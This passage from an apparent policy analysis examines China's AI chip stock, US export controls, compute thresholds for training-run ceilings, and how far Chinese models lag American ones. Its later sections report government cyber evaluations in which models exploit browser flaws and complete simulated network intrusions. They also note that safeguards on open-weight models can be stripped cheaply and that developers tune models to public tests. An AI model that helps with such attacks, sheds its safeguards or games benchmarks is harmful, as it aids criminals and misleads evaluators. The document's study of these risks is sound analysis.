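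The second estimate is based on sellers inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own imports. Reporters found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024, but sales volumes are much harder to establish, and the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The median result is about 700,000 chips.

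The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about things nobody has observed. The 25% detection rate is based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to chip smuggling. Two cases account for almost 90% of the allegedly smuggled chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could later find about 86,000. Megaspeed says it complies with all relevant laws. If its missing chips were found outside China, the first estimate would fall a good deal.

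Other researchers have reached similar totals. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and the Center for a New American Security estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. But the three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the centre's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used part of the centre's method.

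### Why China makes so few chips

China would need fewer smuggled chips if it could make enough of its own. Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China, largely because Nvidia's legal sales there had stopped. Worldwide, Huawei still produces far less than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and at most 6% within the uncertainty ranges of the estimates.

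Chipmaking machines are one limit on China's production of advanced chips. SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, doesn't have ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it has to build up fine patterns in several passes with older ones. This is slow and expensive, and the patterns are still coarser. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

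Yield, the share of finished chips that work, is another. A speck of dust or a misprint can ruin a piece of silicon, and a larger piece is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the piece. Suppose that only 20% of pieces measuring 665 square millimetres come out clean. With the same defect rate, 38% of pieces measuring 400 square millimetres would. (The 20% is invented, but the areas are real.) Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. For its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, it depends more on SMIC and has shrunk the pieces to about 400. More of them work, but each does less, and an Ascend 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

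For now, high-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Chinese chip production. Before American controls on this memory took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower type of memory that suits only some kinds of work, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

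CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period, because its chips are improving faster. Multiplying the two ratios gives Nvidia an overall lead of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output.

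These comparisons use theoretical speeds, which probably overstate Huawei's performance in practice. Its software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, it couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Huawei is stronger in networking. It already connects 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack, and it plans systems of 8,192. Connecting slow chips this way can help them do more useful work, although data crossing such a large system has to pass through shared links that may be congested.

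Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba also design AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory, so they add little to China's total production. Epoch AI calculates that, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be about ten times China's entire legal stock at the end of 2025, but still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

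### Horinger and Colossus 2

Analysts can check some of these estimates against satellite images. Huawei owns a large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such images to reconstruct its growth. Analysts can tell when a building starts operating because its cooling fans are turning and cars appear outside. The first building was running by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with about 81,000.

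Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. In late 2026, Colossus 2 therefore has about as much computing power as all the AI chips that China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI expects a fourth building to bring Horinger to about 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026, and a fifth to bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. Each H100-equivalent there uses about 2.1 kilowatts, roughly double what it would use at a site full of Nvidia chips. The extra power use is a serious drawback only where electricity is scarce.

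### American export controls

The United States has tried to limit China's supply of chips since before ChatGPT was released, though it has sometimes eased its restrictions. It put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips above certain specifications, and it tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a slower chip that complied with them. According to Epoch AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which added only as much computing power as about 220,000 H100s. In April 2025 the department restricted the H20 as well. It allowed sales again in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

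The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200, which is about six times as fast as an H20. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The revision replaced the presumption that licenses for H200 sales to China would be refused with a review of each application on its merits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so sales on that scale would have more than doubled China's stock.

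Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by July 2026, and the US government was not the main cause. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was issuing import licences case by case, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came only in August. Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

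Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 each, a typical price for an H100 in the smuggling cases, that would be just under 100,000 chips, and probably fewer because the H200 costs more. The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

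Weak orders are consistent with Scott Bessent's explanation that Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips, but Beijing's licensing makes it hard to tell what the companies wanted. Epoch AI says Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware whenever they can get it, so they may have ordered little because they expected their own government to refuse permission.

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them abroad. Guidance from June 2026, summarised in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), made clear that selling advanced chips to a company headquartered in China requires a licence anywhere in the world. But the rules generally allowed a Malaysian company, for example, to buy the chips and rent them out. A Biden-era rule would have required licences for chip exports almost everywhere, but the Trump administration announced in 2025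 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it was slow to introduce a replacement. In the meantime, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

The November 2026 rule is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Unless the buyer is American, it also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of smuggling unusually high. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

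"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as a single system count as one, which should stop a Chinese developer from staying under the limit by splitting a large training run among linked sites.

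The rule exempts the recommender systems that choose what people see on shopping and social media sites. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops frontier models, so a data centre operator that rents chips to it would have to know which of the two the chips were used for. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that data centres must identify their end users, but identifying ByteDance wouldn't show how it was using the chips.

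China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). It is too early to say how well the rule works, but if it does, Chinese companies will lose computing power that neither of Epoch AI's estimates counted as theirs. China's measured share could therefore stay the same while the amount its developers can use falls.

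### What a holdout would need

Whether all this leaves China with enough chips to break a ceiling depends on the ceiling. The number of H100-equivalents needed for a training run is

N = F ÷ (r × u × T)

where F is the size of the run in FLOP, r is the speed of one H100, u is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Most training uses 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% is a reasonable value for u. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. One H100 therefore performs

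9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

in 90 days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the ceiling in two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would need about 325,000 H100-equivalents. A run ten times larger would need 3.25 million.

The next table compares these numbers with China's stock at the end of 2025, for different amounts of smuggling. The last row gives the world's stock, assumed to be 21 million.

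| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share needed for 10²⁷ FLOP | Share needed for 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, legal chips only | 1.2 million | 27% | 271% |
| China, with low smuggling estimate | 1.5 million | 22% | 218% |
| China, with median smuggling estimate | 1.9 million | 17% | 175% |
| China, with high smuggling estimate | 2.8 million | 12% | 116% |
| World | 21 million | 1.5% | 15% |

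China could break a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP if it stayed outside the agreement. A run of that size needs only 1.5% of the world's computing power, and China has several times that on any of the estimates. Even if there had been no smuggling, about a quarter of China's chips would be enough. The dispute over whether China has 5% or 10% of the world's computing power does not affect this conclusion.

At the end of 2025, China did not have enough chips to complete a 10²⁸ FLOP training run in 90 days, even if it used every chip in the country and the highest smuggling estimate is correct. The United States had enough, and would have needed only about a fifth of its chips if it held 72% of the world's stock. A ceiling at this level would therefore have depended far more on US participation than on China's.

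The assumption most likely to fail in this calculation is that someone can gather the chips in one place, or link them well enough that distance doesn't matter. Holding 325,000 H100-equivalents would take four sites the size of Horinger. The chips belong to different Chinese companies, which use many of them to serve customers. Some of the smuggled chips are probably scattered among buyers who ordered a few hundred at a time. The government could order companies to pool their chips, but moving them would take time, and the companies would lose a lot of business.

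Chinese developers also have little experience of training on so many domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's average product in 2026, they would equal about 29,000 H100s. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would need eleven times as many at 40% utilization. Utilization might be lower at that scale, because chips spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows. At 20%, the run would need 650,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's stock on the median estimate. Committing that many to one model would be difficult, but a determined government could do it.

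Other assumptions may overstate how many chips the holdout would need. A developer could take longer than 90 days, and a run twice as long needs half as many chips. Some developers do much of their training with 8-bit numbers, which could halve the chips needed again. With both changes, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is what Horinger has now. Under the original assumptions, Horinger alone could complete the run in about a year if its chips performed as well as Nvidia's, while Colossus 2 would need about 25 days.

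If the ceiling were much lower, a holdout's share of world compute would hardly matter. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 325 H100s could exceed in 90 days. The new American rule on renting wouldn't help much, because a Chinese company could rent 760 H100s, just within the threshold, and perform more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. No plausible export control could keep China's stock below a few hundred chips. A ceiling this low would hold everywhere only if China enforced it, along with every other country that has a moderately large data centre.

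A country outside the agreement can also add chips, so it may eventually be able to exceed a ceiling that is now beyond its reach. Adding Huawei's 2026 output and Nvidia's licensed sales to the median estimate would bring China to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, not counting other Chinese chips or any smuggled in 2026. That is close to the 3.25 million needed for 10²⁸ FLOP. China would still have to devote nearly all of its chips to a single run, which any government is unlikely to do while its companies need chips to serve customers.

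The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, the share of it needed for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP falls from 15% to about 6% in one year and 2.5% in two. A country can therefore fall further behind the United States every year and still come closer to being able to exceed a fixed limit on computing power, because that ability depends on its own stock of chips.

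If the coalition's controls became airtight at the end of 2026 and Huawei made a million H100-equivalents in each of the next two years, China would have a little under 5 million by the end of 2028, even if none of its older chips wore out. That production figure is generous for 2027 if Huawei has only Chinese memory. A 90-day run of 10²⁸ FLOP would still take about two-thirds of China's total. By 2030, if Chinese memory production went as well as Epoch AI's optimistic case allows, one year of Huawei's output would be enough for several such runs. Controls could therefore keep runs of 10²⁸ FLOP out of China's practical reach for perhaps three or four years. They could not do this for runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, because Huawei could replace the 325,000 H100-equivalents needed for one in about four months at its 2028 production rate.

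A high limit on training compute can fail in its purpose even if no one exceeds it, because better algorithms produce equally capable models with less compute. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP could match today's 10²⁸ FLOP run in about two years. China already has enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An agreement without China could keep Chinese companies from doing the largest training runs for a while, but it would have to lower its limit as algorithms improved, bringing the limit closer to what those companies can already do.

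## How good Chinese models are and how widely they are used

Most testers in 2026 found Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones, and some widely reported figures show a gap of only a few per cent. The gap would be larger if it depended on computing power alone. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, and at the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer with a sevenfold disadvantage would need about 1.8 years to match a leading model.

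### What a 2.7% gap means

In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* said that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model leading by 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena converts the votes into ratings using the Elo system from chess. In March, the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

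In an Elo system, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the difference between the ratings. With d = 39, the share is 0.556. Leaving ties aside, people would therefore prefer the American model about 56% of the time and the Chinese one about 44%.

The 2.7% means very little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any predictions. The same 39-point gap would then be 1.6%, or 8.4% if Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead.

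The 56% is informative, but it measures which answers people like. Voters may favour longer answers or a particular style, and they can't always tell whether an answer is correct. If most requests are easy enough for any good model, two models could get similar votes and still differ a lot on hard problems. In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was only 5 points behind the leading American model, which people would have preferred about 51% of the time. In March 2026 the American lead on this measure was slightly larger but still small.

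ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new record low of around 3%. Stanford HAI's figure for March was lower than either of these, so the percentages can't all be on the same scale, and putting them in date order doesn't show whether China is catching up.

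### The gap in months

A lag in months doesn't depend on where a scale starts. Testers look for the first American model that did as well as a new Chinese one, and count the time between the two releases:

lag = release date of the Chinese model − release date of the first American model with a similar score

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025. On cyber tasks, which test how well a model can attack computer systems, CAISI found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier, in February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer ones it performed like Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

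The table below adds some later results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) covers a model Moonshot AI announced in October.

| Source | Ability | Model | Date of model or finding | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
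| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber, longer tasks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Judging furniture assembly from photos | Best open-weight models | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| EconoTimes | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 93 days |

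Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, though some come from other countries. The top three in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (April 2026) all came from Chinese companies (Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek). However, some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Dola-Seed's Arena rating in March was 10 points higher than the best open-weight model's, so it can't have been open-weight. Epoch AI's figures may therefore overstate the Chinese lag a little.

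The lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If American progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to 16 points.

Most of the lags in the table are close to the six months that Scher and colleagues thought an American pause might gain. They are far shorter than the 1.8 years estimated from the two countries' computing power. That estimate assumes that each country uses all its chips for one model. American companies divide theirs among several competing laboratories and many users, so their largest training run need not be seven times the size of China's largest. Bloomberg Intelligence also thinks Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently, perhaps at some cost in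 performance. Chinese developers can also learn from American models, which saves them some of the computing that the leaders had to do.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at cyber tasks for only a month. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said Moonshot's success showed that Z.ai's "was not a one-off".

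*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments that the British and American institutes ran together on the new model. The first, ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, making the target run any code the attacker wants. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

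In the second experiment, the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 computers and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of theirs.

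One success in ten may be enough for a criminal who can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The 10% is a very rough estimate because it comes from a single success. The simulated network was also easier to attack than most real ones. It had no defenders, the attacker faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the builders had deliberately left a way through.

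Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. That beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench. Epoch AI's cyber index puts it six to seven months behind. Epoch's result is a better guide to the overall gap, because a developer can choose to publicise the tests its model does best on.

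A model's score can vary greatly between versions of the same test. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, a set of computing tasks, and 28.3 on version 3.0.

GLM-5.3 could do harm despite its lag. Epoch AI's researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases of the browser, GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer that found Z.ai's newest model about as good at building complete attacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

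An agreement meant to keep such an ability from criminals would fail once a freely available model had it, no matter how far ahead the best American models were. A six-month lead would only give defenders six months to prepare.

### Why the gap may be larger or smaller than it looks

Developers can train a model on questions from public tests, on purpose or by accident, and its scores then exaggerate what it can do. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers are much less likely to have seen. The gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on the private tests. Part of the difference may arise because people who run private tests often use an outside company to host the open models, and a badly configured host can lower the models' scores.

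Results from October 2026 are consistent with this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines many tests into one index. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's model of that name 55 points and fourth place. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026), a South Korean report, puts the model only 3 points behind the leader. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with further post-training.

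Days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a new version that gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46 points, 12 behind the leader, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash both scored 32, below Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

Secrecy may not explain the whole change, because the new index also gives more weight to practical tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Kimi K3.1 Pro could have lost points because it is worse at those tasks, even if it was never tuned to the old questions. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, scored 28% on a programming test in the new index, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 25.7%. The test has 132 tasks from real open-source projects, whose maintainers judge whether they would accept the model's changes.

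American developers also tune their models to tests. Stanford HAI notes that critics accused Meta in 2025 of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to improve its rankings, which Meta disputed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as primarily English-language, which could slightly favour American models because the index may miss some of what Chinese models do well in Chinese.

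Training on the outputs of American models makes the gap harder to interpret. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs. A model trained this way may copy the original model's answers on familiar tasks without becoming as good at unfamiliar ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber tasks.

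A model that can attack networks is no less dangerous because it gained that ability by copying an American model. But the more Chinese developers rely on American models, the more a pause in American development would slow them once they had caught up.

Unreleased models can also distort the measured lag. Testers date a model from its release, although its developer may have had it for months. A better measure would be

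true lag = measured lag + time the American model waited for release − time the Chinese model waited

If the measured lag is four months, but the American company waited three months before releasing its model and the Chinese company waited one, the true lag is six months. Mythos Preview shows that American developers sometimes hold back a strong model. Chinese developers may do so too, and outsiders rarely know how long either side has waited.

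Safeguards can make the gap between American and Chinese models smaller for users than in tests. CAISI and AISI switched off the safeguards on American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. With its own safeguards on, Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack the institutes asked for. An attacker might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one.

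Estimates of the gap from outside the testing institutes vary more widely. A Chinese translation of the Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) puts it at 3 to 12 months. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Private tests and unreleased models suggest that the true gap is larger than most public scores imply, but a gap of several years would be very hard to reconcile with GLM-5.3's performance against Firefox.

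### Who uses Chinese models outside China

Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports some of their findings. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. They help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that cost at least $5,000 each to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months.

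The third company was Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and the committees were arguing for a position. They announced their findings in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release whose title describes China as trying to get American companies "addicted". But the companies' reasons for using Chinese models are easy to understand. The two committee chairmen concede that American developers had not matched the models' price, performance and flexibility. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly argues that the American strategy of focusing on frontier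 models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

Total use is much harder to measure, because each of the usual indicators misses a different part of it. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing for their models, which anyone can download free. The revenue of Chinese AI firms, about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's by Epoch AI's count, is therefore a poor measure of how many people use their models.

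Download counts include free use, but they don't measure how much each model is used after it is downloaded. Airbnb might download a model once and use it to serve millions of guests, while a student might download ten models and never run most of them. Automated systems can also download the same files every time they restart. When someone modifies a Chinese model and publishes it under a new name, later downloads may not count as Chinese.

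OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account, provides a more direct measure. It counts the tokens, or pieces of words, that models read and write, but only for requests that pass through it. Its figures exclude Airbnb's use of Qwen models, which run on other servers, and use by a bank that buys directly from OpenAI. Developers who choose a service because it makes comparing prices easy are probably more willing than most to use a cheap Chinese model.

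Tokens are also an imperfect measure of how much work a model does. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro used 150 million tokens to complete its tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. If a Chinese model needs 1.7 times as many tokens for the same job, a token count would record 1.7 times as much work.

Measuring spending instead would err the other way. According to *Red Lines*, Chinese models on OpenRouter can cost as little as a seventeenth of what similar American models cost. If half the tokens on a service went to a Chinese model at that price and half to an American one, the Chinese share of spending would be

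(1/17) ÷ (1 + 1/17) = 1/18 ≈ 5.6%

The same traffic could therefore be reported as showing that China has half the market or almost none of it. A survey of companies would avoid some of these problems, but many companies couldn't answer it accurately. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a supplier can adapt and rename a Chinese model and build it into a product without disclosing the model's origin.

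### Why rules made without China can't control downloaded models

A coalition without China would find it harder to keep out downloaded Chinese models than Chinese AI services, because someone who has downloaded a model needs no further contact with China. The coalition could still regulate its own companies. If the United States banned Qwen, Airbnb would very likely stop using it, because it has lawyers and investors and would risk a great deal by breaking the law. But the ban would not stop a criminal who already had the model's files. In late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China and a DeepSeek model. A South Korean law against using DeepSeek would probably not have deterred the attacker,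 who was already committing a crime.

Rules about how a model behaves don't help much either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or potentially dangerous biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. Even if Chinese developers trained their models to refuse, users could remove the refusals. CAISI notes that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, and the House committee estimates that removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A testing standard for open-weight models would therefore have to cover whether a developer may publish the weights at all.

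Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3, giving the model to vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their most capable cyber models and have set no date for general access. Z.ai's delay gave defenders a short head start, but two weeks is not long for a company to find a flaw, fix it and get its customers to install the update.

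Nor could a later agreement undo a release. If China signed a treaty in 2028, it could order Z.ai and Moonshot to take down their files, and other members could order websites to remove their copies. Every private copy would still work. Suppose only 1,000 people had kept a model, and each had a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them did so would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. Real compliance would probably be much lower, and one surviving copy is enough to make more.

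Hardware limits who can run the largest models, at least for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 H100s. That is more than most individuals could obtain, and slightly more than the 16 H100-equivalents that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. But the model would also fit on 11 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but the same arithmetic speed, so they would count as only 11 H100-equivalents and fall under the limit. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

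Downloaded weights could also weaken a ceiling on training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai says all the improvement came from further post-training. Anyone with enough chips could start from a published Chinese model and improve it. A ceiling that counted only the FLOP in the new training run would leave out the computing already used to train the original model. The ceiling would need to include both, and inspectors would then need to know which model a developer had started from.

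A late agreement would still help. It could stop new releases, and old models become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws those models can find. This works better for software than for biology, because vulnerabilities in the human body are harder to fix. Each year without an agreement, developers also release stronger models that nobody can withdraw.

### What China's draft export controls would change

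For now, only the Chinese government can legally stop a Chinese developer in China from publishing a model, and it may soon have a more direct way to do so. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use Chinese models in those ways.

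The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect the copies of Qwen that Airbnb uses. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

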